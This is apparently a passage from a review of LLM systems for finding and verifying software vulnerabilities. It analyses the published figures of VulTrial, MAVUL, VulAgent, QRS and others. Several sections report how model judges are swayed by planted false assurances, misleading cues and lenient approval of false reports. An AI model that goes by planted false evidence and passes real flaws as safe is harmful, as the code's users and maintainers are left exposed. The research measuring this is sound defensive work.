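By the theorem, precision rises if the verifier removes some of the finders' false reports, adds none and removes no true ones. Precision does not fall under the proof's weaker condition, which is that the share of false reports removed (r) is at least as large as the share of true reports removed (m). In the experiment, the verifier removed 41 of the 119 false reports (r = 34%) and no true ones (m = 0), so precision became 132 / (132 + 78) = 62.9%.

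The formula holds for any filter, with or without a language model. The assumption about m needs evidence, because recall falls by exactly that share. With the same reports, a verifier that removed 80% of the false ones and half of the true ones would raise precision to 73.5%, well above the 3+1 system's, but lose 66 of the 132 flaws. The theorem also assumes that the verifier adds no false reports, although the verifier is told to look for flaws that the finders missed.

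Another part of the theorem treats the finders and the verifier as players in a game. It shows that the finders should work carefully if the penalty for a rejected report outweighs the extra effort. The finders in the experiment receive no feedback on whether the verifier rejected their reports, so this incentive cannot explain the measured gain.

A verifier of about the same size behaved very differently in a small Java experiment. In *Beyond QASecClaw*, Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B eight warnings about null pointers, four of them real. For the real ones, the prompt included a counterexample from a program-checking tool, an input that triggers the error. Over three runs, the model dismissed the false warnings all 12 times, but it also dismissed the real ones 11 times out of 12. Five reviewers with different roles did no better than one. Fifty reviewers used 49 times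 as many tokens as one and still dismissed nearly every real defect.

The eight warnings came from a single program template, so the exact rate means little. But this reviewer removed a larger share of the false warnings than of the true ones, which satisfies the theorem's weaker condition, and it would still have let almost every defect through. Wang's result of m = 0 therefore covers one model, one set of instructions and one simple test set.

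Al Mamun and colleagues also found that a reviewing model can judge the wrong thing. They showed models valid counterexamples for flawed programs and asked whether to accept them. The models rejected 70% to 100% of the counterexamples. In the answers the researchers inspected, the stated reason was the flaw in the program, which was exactly what the counterexample demonstrated. An ordinary program that compared the code version, input range and other recorded details made no mistakes on these cases, though the researchers had built the cases so that such a comparison would work.

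### VulTrial's courtroom

The 3+1 verifier hears only from agents that are looking for flaws. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, added an agent that argues for the defence. Their system, VulTrial, has four roles:

- The security researcher acts as prosecutor and lists possible vulnerabilities, with a reason and a likely impact for each.
- The code author acts as defence lawyer and either refutes each claim or concedes it and proposes a repair.
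- The moderator, in the role of the judge, summarises both sides neutrally.
- The review board acts as the jury. It reads the code and all the arguments, rates each claim as valid, partially valid or invalid, and adds a severity and a recommended action.

VulTrial flags a function only if the board finds at least one claim valid, rates it highly severe and recommends an immediate fix. It therefore does not flag a function whose flaws are real but only moderately severe.

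In one example, a function does not check for negative array positions, so an attacker can read memory outside the array. The security researcher reported this flaw and also claimed that the function mishandled data types. The code author conceded the first claim but disputed the second. The board rated the first claim valid and highly severe and the second only partially valid, and VulTrial flagged the function.

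The researchers tested VulTrial on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They compared it with a single model that reasons step by step and with GPTLens, which they adapted to ordinary code. The results below are for GPT-4o. Recall and false positive rate are calculated from the published pair results.

| System | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
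| Single model | 9.2% | 6.7% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 6.4% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 11.5% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| VulTrial, trained moderator | 22.1% | 11.7% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| The same without the code author | 14.5% | 9.9% | 78.2% | 73.6% |

Widyasari and colleagues emphasise that VulTrial got twice as many pairs right as the single model, but it also flagged three times as much code. Recall and the false positive rate both roughly tripled, so precision on this balanced set stayed at about 53%. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones, as Cichoń and Dmitruk do, leaves a real but small improvement, from 2.5 points for the single model to 7.1 for VulTrial.

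With GPT-3.5, most of the improvement disappears. VulTrial raised the share of correct pairs from 6.2% to 15.6%, but it also raised the share of reversed pairs from 5.5% to 14.3%. It got 68 pairs right and reversed 62, which is close to what random flagging would produce.

GPTLens did poorly because its critic approved too many proposals. The system turns the critic's scores into a final mark from 0 to 9 for each proposal, and flags a function if any proposal reaches 5. With GPT-3.5, the median mark was 7.25, and GPTLens flagged both versions in 89% of pairs. The critic had been useful for ranking proposals about contracts that were all vulnerable, but it rarely rejected every proposal about a safe function.

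### What the defence and the moderator contribute

The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding a code author that argues against the reports. The false positive rate fell from 73.6% to 47.1%, but recall also fell, from 78.2% to 57.5%. The team flagged 36% fewer safe functions and 26% fewer vulnerable ones, so the defence helped it distinguish the two versions. The theorem's assumption that review removes no true findings does not hold on these real functions.

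The evidence for the moderator is less reliable. According to the paper, removing it reduces the share of correct pairs from 22.1% to 7.4%. But all four pair results without the moderator are identical to those for a different team of agents, three of which the researchers had trained, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Training the moderator on 50 pairs of functions raised the share of pairs the team judged correctly from 18.6% to 22.1% and made the moderator's summaries about 16% shorter. Training the code author had the opposite effect. It went from conceding two claims for each one it refuted to refuting four for each one it conceded, and the team cleared both versions in 72% of pairs.

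More rounds of argument also made the results worse. The team got 22.1% of pairs right with one round and 18.6% with three. The code author conceded more claims as the discussion went on, and the team flagged both versions more often. No agent could open another file or run a test, so the extra rounds added no new evidence about the code.

### MAVUL's analyst and architect

*MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lets the finder, called the "analyst", look up more code between rounds. The analyst starts with one function and can request the functions that call it, the functions it calls, and the text of any of these. A "security architect" then reads the analyst's reasoning and either agrees or explains what is wrong and what the analyst must check next. They continue until they agree or have completed three rounds. If they still disagree, the analyst's last answer stands.

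The researchers told the architect to be neutral. When they gave it an opposing role, it sometimes criticised details of the reasoning even though it agreed with the verdict, and the two agents could not reach a consensus.

In the paper's example, the analyst found no flaw in a function that copies part of a file into memory. The architect objected that the function checks the length only with an assertion, which developers can switch off in the finished program. The analyst looked again and reported the known flaw, a buffer overflow. A verifier that can only reject reports could not have corrected this missed detection.

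The test used 200 C and C++ pairs derived from PrimeVul, with GPT-4o in every role. A separate judge, also GPT-4o, was given the published flaw and the repair. It counted a detection only if the report described that flaw, and it ignored reports of other problems in the repaired version. The table again includes recall and false positive rates calculated from the pair results.

| System | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Recall | False positive rate |
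|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone, no code lookup | 1.5% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 74.5% |
| Analyst alone, with lookup | 3.5% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Analyst and architect, no lookup | 9.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| MAVUL | 17.5% | 33.5% | 23.0% | 39.0% |
| GPTLens | 13.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 43.5% |
| VulTrial | 8.0% | 17.5% | 17.0% | 26.5% |

The share of correct pairs rose from 3.5% with one round to 10.0% with two and 17.5% with three. The paper concludes that the dialogue and the ability to look up code are both essential. But adding the architect to an analyst that could already look up code raised recall by 19.5 points and the false positive rate by 23.5 points. By these figures, the architect mainly made the analyst report more flaws.

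The figures are doubtful because every system reversed more pairs than it got right. A detector that treats both versions alike should reverse at most a quarter of pairs on average, yet the analyst alone reversed 67% and MAVUL 33.5%. Either these systems report a flaw more often after developers have fixed it, or the judge made many mistakes. The latter seems more likely, although the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand and found the judge more than 95% accurate.

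Without the judge, when only the yes-or-no answers are compared, MAVUL gets 24.0% of pairs right and VulTrial 22.0%, a difference of four pairs. With the judge, these shares fall to 17.5% and 8.0%. Only five of the 44 pairs that VulTrial had right by the yes-or-no comparison remained right under the judge. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to reports that gave the correct verdict but named the wrong type of flaw. MAVUL's lead over VulTrial therefore depends almost entirely on how the judge model rated the reports.

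### Models that agree too readily

Research on model judges suggests that a reviewing model may accept many false reports. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged all the feedback. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model.

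High overall accuracy can hide this tendency, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The same tendency would do more harm in reviewing a vulnerability finder's candidates, which are often mostly false. In the earlier 1,000-function example, a verifier that kept 96% of the true candidates and 75% of the false ones would raise precision only from 8.3% to 10.4%.

Judging feedback for students is a different task from checking a security report, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, Wang's verifier showed a similar pattern. A reviewer that accepts most reports loses few real flaws, and this one kept every true finding along with about two thirds of the false alarms.

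Using more judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a "minority veto", which rejects an item if any four judges object. This still rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback, and they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

The same bias distorts published precision figures when a model does the checking. If g is the true share of valid reports, v⁺ the share of valid reports that the judge accepts and v⁻ the share of invalid ones that it rejects, then the judge accepts a share

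g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻).

A judge that accepts 96% of real reports (v⁺) and rejects only 25% of false ones (v⁻) can hide large differences between systems. If 70% of one system's reports are real and 50% of another's are, the judge would accept about 90% of the first system's reports and 86% of the second's, so a 20-point gap in precision would shrink to about 4 points. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five of the models to estimate each judge's two rates and correct for them, which reduced the largest error in estimated precision to 1.2%. The correction assumes that a judge's rates stay the same for every system it evaluates.

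*Judging the Judges* (2024) had already found this bias. It modelled a judge as giving the correct verdict part of the time and otherwise approving answers with a fixed probability. That probability was well above one half for most of the models it tested, and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several of them.

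### Who checks the verifier

Few studies compare a verifier's decisions with those of a person who has not seen them. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) does so for a system that looks for missing permission checks in web applications, including IDORs like those in Semgrep's tests. The system, published in October 2026, lists the addresses at which an application accepts requests. For each address, an agent states what the code should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would violate the guarantee. The researchers compared this with a version that asks the agent only for the type of flaw and a reason, without describing such a request.

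Both versions were tested on 30 published flaws, 18 of them in Python applications. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked a random sample of the reports against the code. It confirmed 50.8% of the sampled reports from the full system and 40.5% of those from the simpler version, which suggests that the extra step increases the share of reports that are correct.

One of the researchers, who works in security, then reviewed 100 of these reports without seeing the verifier's decisions or which version had produced them. The comparison covers the 73 reports that both the researcher and the model classified as claims about permissions.

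| | Full system | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the verifier confirmed | 50% | 43% |
| Reports the person confirmed | 42% | 43% |
| Decisions on which they agreed | 82% | 89% |

The full system's advantage appeared only in the verifier's decisions, although the verifier and the person agreed on 85% of the reports, which would normally be good support for using a model. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 38 reports from the full system and 35 from the simpler one. If those were the sizes, the full system's lead in the verifier's decisions comes from three reports. Duarte and colleagues therefore do not claim that the person confirmed the gain in precision. They rely instead on the number of reports, which fell from 119 to 77 per application while the number of known flaws found rose from 18 to 19.

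The full system's reports name a guarantee, the relevant code and a request that would break the guarantee. This detail may make a false report more convincing to a model, but the researchers did not test that. The human answers could also be wrong, since they come from one person on the research team.

In the same study, agreement was higher on the easier task of comparing reports with the published description of a flaw, where another model agreed with the person in 81 of 85 cases. A verifier in a real audit has no such description, so a verifier's accuracy on known flaws probably overstates its accuracy on unknown ones.

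A reviewing model can also approve a report that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) presents VERA, which breaks a model's explanation of a C or C++ memory flaw into separate claims and checks many of them with an ordinary program. Model judges missed 87% of the reasoning errors that these checks detected. The figure covers only errors that such a program can catch, but for those errors a team can use the program instead of a second model.

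*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the candidate report may bias a judge, and that invented claims are hard to recognise without checking them against the repository. Wang's verifier and VulTrial's review board could not make that check because they saw only a single function and the arguments about it.

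## Checking a report against the surrounding code

A verifier can test a report more strictly if the report states facts that the verifier can check in the code. The most useful are the path outside input takes to the dangerous operation, the conditions under which that operation does harm, and any guard, such as a length check, that blocks the path.

Suppose a finder reports that a C function copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The name arrives in a network request and passes through two other functions before the copy. It overflows the buffer if it has more than 63 characters, since C adds a byte to mark the end of the text. If the first function rejects names longer than 63 characters, the overflow can't happen and the report is wrong. If it only rejects names longer than 100, names of 64 to 100 characters still overflow the buffer, so the flaw is real.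 The verifier therefore has to find the check, often in another function, and compare it with the operation it should protect.

### How VulAgent builds and tests a hypothesis

*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that turns each report into a hypothesis, consisting of a path and its conditions, and then tries to disprove it. A later version of the paper (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has almost the same design and main results, but adds a test of the individual checks and an example of a false alarm that the team failed to remove.

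VulAgent examines one function at a time, in five steps:

1. A dispatcher chooses the finders. Three always run: one looks for suspicious patterns, one follows control and data flow, and one examines the use of memory. The dispatcher can add specialists for areas such as file access, permissions or cryptography. All of them have instructions to report generously, because the later steps remove false alarms.
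2. An aggregator merges reports of the same type of flaw at the same place.
3. A planner writes a hypothesis for each remaining report. It traces a path from input that an attacker could control to the dangerous operation and lists the conditions. It may not drop a path because of a guard, and instead records the guard as something to check.
4. A condition checker compares each condition with the function and the code around it, using information from analysis tools such as Joern, which maps a program's calls and data flow. It labels the condition valid, plausible or contradicted. If the code contradicts a condition that the hypothesis needs, the report is rejected.
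5. A path checker assumes that the remaining conditions hold and looks for guards ahead of the dangerous operation. It rejects the report if they block the way.

In the paper's illustration, a function copies text into a buffer, and the hypothesis is that the text can be too long. Two calls earlier, another function rejects anything over 256 characters, so the condition checker marks the hypothesis as contradicted. But the illustration doesn't give the buffer's size, and the earlier check prevents an overflow only if the buffer holds at least 257 bytes.

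### What the 36% reduction means

Wang and colleagues tested VulAgent on the same 435 PrimeVul pairs used to test VulTrial, the courtroom system, and on SVEN, a hand-checked set of repaired functions in C, C++ and Python. The SVEN percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 pairs. They compared VulAgent with a single model, GPTLens, VulTrial, a discussion between a "developer" and a "tester", a small trained model and Semgrep's static analyser.

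The table compares VulAgent with VulTrial and two reduced versions of VulAgent, all using GPT-4o. Recall is calculated from the published pair results. Pairs in which a system flags both versions add equally to recall and the false positive rate, so recall minus the false positive rate equals the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs.

| System | PrimeVul recall | PrimeVul false positive rate | SVEN recall | SVEN false positive rate |
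|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial | 59.8% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| VulAgent | 53.3% | 36.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Without the condition checker | 66.4% | 61.1% | 75.9% | 62.7% |
| Without the path checker | 68.6% | 65.0% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

VulAgent's claimed reduction of about 36% in the false positive rate is relative to VulTrial's rate. It is the average of a 30% reduction on PrimeVul (16 percentage points) and a 42% reduction on SVEN (40 points). VulAgent also found fewer real flaws than VulTrial, 232 instead of 260 on PrimeVul and 63 instead of 82 on SVEN. Its precision was higher on both balanced sets, 59% instead of 53% on PrimeVul and 58% instead of 51% on SVEN.

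The reduction in false positives does not hold against every baseline. The paper reports a false positive rate of 30.8% for the single model on PrimeVul, which is lower than VulAgent's. The pair results in the VulTrial study put the single model's rate at about 17%. But that model rarely flagged anything and missed most of the flaws.

Both checks reduced false positives, but their effect on recall differed between the datasets. On PrimeVul, adding the path checker to the rest of the team lowered the false positive rate by 28 points and recall by 15. On SVEN, the condition checker removed six false positives without lowering recall. The full team averaged 8.8 model calls per function and produced more than twice as much text as VulTrial.

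A further test on SVEN isolated the effect of the checks by telling every system which type of flaw to look for. A single model that answered directly flagged 61 of the 83 vulnerable functions and 41 of the repaired ones, while VulAgent's checks flagged 36 and 17. The checks avoided 24 false alarms but missed 25 more flaws, so accuracy on this balanced set was about the same (61.4% with the checks and 62.0% for the direct answer). Precision rose from 60% to 68%. The checks would be more useful in ordinary code, where safe functions greatly outnumber vulnerable ones, if the team can tolerate missing more than half of the flaws.

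### How much the surrounding code helped

On PrimeVul, VulAgent judged 28.7% of pairs correctly when it had surrounding code and 17.5% when it did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to context, but the two groups appear to contain different functions. The percentages fit 355 pairs with context and 80 without, and combining groups of those sizes gives exactly the overall result, although the paper's text gives 304 pairs with context. Functions whose context is easy to extract may also be easier to judge.

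SVEN allows a fairer comparison, because the team judged the same pairs with and without context. Context raised the number of correct pairs from 17 to 22 of 83 and lowered the false positive rate from 60% to 55%, with no loss of recall. The gain is small, but it contrasts with Lira and colleagues' finding that added context can reduce recall. VulAgent uses the extra code to answer specific questions, which may explain part of the difference.

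Results also varied by type of flaw. For null pointer dereferences in PrimeVul, VulAgent had a recall of 56% and a false positive rate of 26%. For SQL injection in SVEN, it found every flaw but also flagged 80% of the repaired functions. For path traversal in SVEN, its recall and false positive rate were both 67%. The researchers think the results differ because a null check is often visible inside the function, whereas the code that makes a query or a file path safe may be elsewhere in the project. The paper doesn't report the SVEN results separately for Python and C/C++.

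### A safe function in libevent

The paper's main example comes from libevent, a C library for network programs. The function `search_make_new` builds a full domain name by joining a base name, a dot if one is missing, and an ending. In simplified form and with shorter names, the central lines are:

```c
char *name = malloc(base_len + dot + end_len + 1);
if (name == NULL) return NULL;
memcpy(name, base, base_len);
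if (dot) name[base_len] = '.';
memcpy(name + base_len + dot, end, end_len);
name[base_len + dot + end_len] = 0;
```

The first line reserves memory for both parts, the dot (`dot` is 1 or 0) and a final zero byte. The later lines write exactly that many bytes. VulTrial nevertheless reported five vulnerabilities, all of which a reviewer judged to be false:

| VulTrial's report | Why it is false |
|---|---|
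| The second copy overflows the buffer if an attacker controls `end_len` | The reserved size includes `end_len` |
| The sum in the first line becomes too large for its type, so the program reserves too little memory | The length of the ending comes from the program's own data, not from an attacker |
| The program uses a null pointer if it cannot reserve memory | The second line returns first |
| A negative counter disrupts the loop that selects the ending | The counter has limits, and the loop follows an internal list |
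| An attacker can trigger the assertion at the end of the function and stop the program | Normal execution never reaches it |

A verifier can reject the first and third reports using only the six lines above. The others depend on facts about the rest of libevent, such as which code sets the length of the ending, so a verifier that sees only this function would have to guess whether they are correct.

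VulAgent's own finders raised concerns similar to those in VulTrial's five reports, which VulAgent did not review. Its path checker rejected them all, so the team correctly cleared the function. The published account covers the buffer size, the null check, the internal data and the assertion, but not the loop.

The dataset lists this function under out-of-bounds reads because of another guard near the top, which makes the function return if the base name is empty. Without that guard, the next line would read the character before the start of the name. None of VulTrial's five reports concerned that line. The case study covers only the safe version, so it provides evidence about false alarms but doesn't test whether VulAgent would notice if the guard were missing.

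VulAgent failed on a similar function in cairo, a C graphics library. The repaired function uses the second element of a list without checking that the list has two elements, and writes to a buffer without checking its size. According to the paper, other parts of cairo guarantee that both are safe, but VulAgent had not seen those parts. It labelled the conditions plausible and kept several false reports. Wang and colleagues warn that incomplete context can also lead the team of agents to reject real flaws for lack of supporting evidence.

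### Model-written queries for Python packages

A static analyser can search a whole package for paths, if somebody describes what to look for. Tsigkourakos and Patsakis (2026), in *QRS*, have a language model write those descriptions. QRS has three agents, named Query, Review and Sanitize:

- The Query agent forms ideas about possible flaws in a Python package and writes a CodeQL query for each. If a query does not run, it gets up to three attempts to repair it.
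- The Review agent reads the code around each match, traces data from its entry point to the dangerous operation, and judges whether an attacker could exploit it. For candidates it accepts, it also drafts a proof of concept.
- The Sanitize agent starts with a clean context and judges each finding from the recorded evidence alone. It also checks whether the code is only a test or an internal part of the package that outsiders cannot reach.

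The first experiment used package versions with 20 known CVEs. The prompts guided the search by directing the agents to selected weakness types and describing signs of true and false reports. Four combinations of models found 10, 12, 15 and 16 of the CVEs, and together they found 19.

The often-quoted detection accuracy of 90.6% is the share of one configuration's verdicts that agreed with a human reviewer (29 of 32). Judging by the published rates, the system correctly accepted 20 findings, correctly rejected nine and wrongly accepted three. This configuration found 15 of the 20 CVEs, but its published recall is 100% because the calculation covers only findings that reached the final verdict, which leaves out any CVE that no query matched.

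The one CVE that every configuration missed was in the web framework FastAPI. In some cases, another website could make a user's browser send requests that the framework accepted. The flaw depends on which requests browsers send without first checking that the server allows them, and no single line of code looks dangerous, so it is hard to express as a path in a query.

For the second experiment, Tsigkourakos and Patsakis ran ten configurations on the 100 most-downloaded Python packages, without guidance about what to look for. The 39 findings consist of 29 CVEs that were already public, five new CVEs and five problems that maintainers acknowledged without assigning a CVE. Some of the 29 are old, including one from 2014 that is attributed to Pillow 12.0.0. According to the paper, these known CVEs either have been patched or remain as documented unsafe uses of a package.

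The comparison with other tools has a similar problem. QRS scores 39 out of 39, Bandit 11 and CodeQL's standard queries zero, but the list of 39 vulnerabilities contains only those QRS found, so it omits any that only another tool could find. The comparison also uses the 39 findings from all ten configurations but the 140 reports from only one, which accounts for 24 of the 39 findings in the published list. Still, the comparison provides some evidence that model-written queries can find flaws that CodeQL's standard queries miss.

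Review removed many candidates, but the remaining list was still unreliable. In the configuration with the most reports, the Sanitize agent cut the accepted findings from 398 to 140. That configuration had a precision of 44% on the 100 packages, and precision across all ten configurations ranged from 22% to 49%. Its accuracy was 93.5%, mainly because most candidates were false and the agents rejected most of the false ones.

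### Two F1 scores from the same Python files

The master's thesis *A Hybrid Multi-Agent Architecture for Enhancing CodeQL Static Analysis* (De Rosa, Polytechnic University of Turin, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.774 for an agent and 0.209 for CodeQL. According to the method chapter, the agent scanned the files independently of CodeQL, and a program then compared both sets of reports with the correct answers. The abstract describes the agent as validating CodeQL's results, but the agent never decided which CodeQL alerts to keep. The experiment therefore compares how well the two find flaws and does not measure verification.

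The test used 26 Python files from real projects, each labelled with one known type of flaw. The agent ran on GPT-5.2.

| Flaw type | Found by the agent | Found by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Command injection | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| All types | 20 of 26 | 3 of 26 |

A system received credit for naming the right type of flaw in a file, even if it identified the wrong line. The headline scores average the F1 scores for the three flaw types, so they ignore reports of any other type, and the agent made many of those. Counting every report, the agent named 20 types correctly and 64 incorrectly, for an F1 of 0.364. CodeQL named three correctly and 31 incorrectly, for an F1 of 0.100.

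The agent scores higher on both measures, and the difference in recall is large. But neither F1 measures false alarms well, because some of the 64 extra reports may describe real flaws that the labels omit, and every file contained at least one flaw. CodeQL may also have been at a disadvantage, because it can follow data between files but was given only individual files from different projects.

### Judging several alerts at once

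QRS and VulAgent both merge duplicate reports before checking them, which saves work. But merging reports that differ in an important detail can force the verifier to make a mistake. For example, if a group contains five reports of real flaws and one false alarm, a verifier that must give one verdict for the whole group has to either accept the false alarm or reject the five real flaws.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, using Burp Suite, a scanner that sends test requests to running web applications. They ran it on two deliberately vulnerable practice sites. The experiment concerns scanner alerts, not source code, but the grouping problem is the same. The scanner made 91 detections, 70 real and 21 false, and grouped them into about 30 alerts. All 21 false detections were in about five alerts that also contained real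 ones.

| Method | False detections removed | Real detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with one verdict per alert | 9 of 21 | 25 of 70 |
| One verdict per detection | 10 of 21 | 22 of 70 |
| One verdict per detection, with detailed instructions | 10 of 21 | 16 of 70 |

A verifier that judges detections separately can always reproduce the result of judging them in groups, by giving every member of a group the same verdict. Separate verdicts therefore can never lower the best achievable result, and may raise it, but a model won't necessarily use this freedom well. Here, separate verdicts alone removed one more false detection and lost three fewer real ones. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only 21 false detections. The further gain from detailed instructions was not statistically significant either.

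Separate verdicts also do not help when true and false cases look alike. For SQL injection, the verifier with detailed instructions removed 10 of the 12 false detections but kept only 5 of the 18 real ones. A database error message can appear after a real injection or after a harmless input that contains SQL, and the model could not tell which had occurred.

VulAgent's rule is safer than grouping by web address because it merges only reports of the same type at the same place. However, two such reports can still describe different paths to that place, and a guard may block one path but not the other.

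### When the evidence itself is wrong

All these checks assume that the verifier notices when a claim about the code is false. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this assumption on C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They built an analyser that lists each sensitive operation in a function, the checks that protect it, and what remains unprotected. Models then used these notes to judge vulnerable and repaired functions.

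The researchers varied only the notes a model received: none, all the true notes, true notes about the operations the repair affected, true notes about other operations, or one of two kinds of false note. A false assurance said that a check missing from a vulnerable function was present, and a false alarm said that a working check in a repaired function was missing or ineffective. A careful reader could disprove either kind from the function alone. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

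True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations tested with all of them, and that rise could be due to chance. False notes had a larger effect, which depended on their direction. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations in the first four configurations.

| Model | Flaws found: true notes → false assurance | Safe functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
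|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

deepseek-chat missed more flaws when the notes contained false assurances, and it correctly marked more of the safe functions as safe when they contained false alarms. The drop in flaws found was similar for deepseek-v4-pro, but that result is based on only 29 functions. The other two models flagged most code regardless of the notes, so assurances had less effect on them.

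Liu and Gao defined an asymmetry score because a model's general readiness to flag code can hide the effect. The score is the increase in "safe" verdicts caused by false assurances minus the increase in "vulnerable" verdicts caused by false alarms, both relative to true notes. For deepseek-chat, these are about 0.11 and −0.12, which gives a score of about 0.23. A score of zero means that a model follows both kinds of false note equally. They then fixed their hypothesis before testing seven new models. The average score was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. For four of the seven, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

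The models' answers suggest why. When a note described a check as missing, the model usually went to that line and found the check, but it often accepted notes that described a check as present. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

To test whether false assurances are harder to disprove because the model has to establish that something is absent, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate call. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect the error once it looked. An earlier trial on 30 pairs is consistent with this. Giving the model a checklist of operations to clear reduced the number of correct pairs from ten to five or six, because it judged more functions safe after working through the list.

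This is a particular risk for a verifier that removes reports by finding guards. If it wrongly believes that a guard exists, the effect is the same as that of a false assurance, and the team discards a real flaw. The experiment did not include such a team, and its models saw single functions and notes with deliberately planted errors. Real analysers make different mistakes, and a model could detect some of them only by reading other files.

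Prompting the model to treat assurances as claims to verify did not help reliably. It raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found despite false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain shrank to eight points and was no longer significant. A separate checking call worked better. The model first compared each assurance with the code, then judged the function using a list of the assurances that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws deepseek-chat found despite false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing accuracy when the assurances were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant.

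The checking call wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings about missing protection and confirmed only 31%, so deleting every refuted warning would discard much of the evidence of real flaws. In development tests, showing the model the contradicted notes improved detection under false assurances by 13 points, about twice as much as withholding them.

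## Reviewers instructed to refute, and the limits of agreement

Most of the reviewers described so far weigh the evidence for a report and then accept or reject it, and models in that role tend to be lenient. Developers can instead tell a reviewer to assume that the report is wrong and find out why. This reviewer, called a refuter, looks for specific evidence against the report, such as an earlier length check or a value that no attacker can control. VulTrial's code author agent also argued against reports, but a board then weighed both sides. In a stricter design, one well-founded objection is enough to reject a report.

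Instructing a reviewer to refute findings may make it reject more of them without making it better at telling real flaws from false alarms. Liu and Gao summarise an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, who added cues to PrimeVul functions, such as an author's name or a note that an earlier analysis had marked the function safe. The cues affected all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code rather than how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) argues that researchers therefore have to measure such effects on both vulnerable and safe code.

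Earlier verdicts can influence a reviewer, which is a reason to withhold the finder's reasoning. A reviewer that sees only the claim has to trace the path through the code on its own. Some developers also choose a reviewer from a different model family, as in the 3+1 system, hoping it will make different mistakes.

### How Refute-or-Promote works

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a system that combines these ideas, published in April 2026. Agarwal developed it alone over 31 days while searching for defects in seven targets, including the encryption libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL. Three or more finders search different parts of the code with different background material, such as a list of past flaws or of the most frequently edited files. Each finder must also say why its candidate might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages:

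1. One advocate argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability, and two refuters argue that it is not. The refuters see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. The candidate survives if the advocate describes a plausible attack and neither refuter finds a reason in the code to reject it.
2. Two advocates and three refuters repeat the exercise. One refuter sees the full record, one sees only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, sees a selective summary.
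3. Agents test the candidate by running the code. Others challenge its severity rating, which they lowered in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured.
4. A critic from another model family receives a short summary and a few places in the code to start from. If it refutes only part of the claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage.

A candidate with strong arguments can reach the critic without a test result, but Agarwal's rules forbid reporting it to the maintainers without one.

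Agarwal cites research by Song in which reviewers with a fresh context did better than those that continued the original session, and further rounds of review made the results worse.

In the first stage, a rejection by any one refuter removes a candidate. Suppose that each of two refuters rejects 60% of false candidates and 10% of real ones, and that their errors are independent. Together they remove 84% of the false candidates but also 19% of the real ones. Agarwal includes advocates to protect real flaws, but under the published rule an advocate can't save a candidate that a refuter rejects, and a weak argument from the advocate is a further reason for rejection.

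### What the rejection rates show

The reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%. In the two later campaigns, on lcms2 and wolfSSL, they rejected 25 of 30. A high rejection rate does not show that the reviewers were accurate, because they may have received mostly poor candidates or rejected nearly everything. The study did not measure recall or report a systematic check of the rejected candidates for real flaws.

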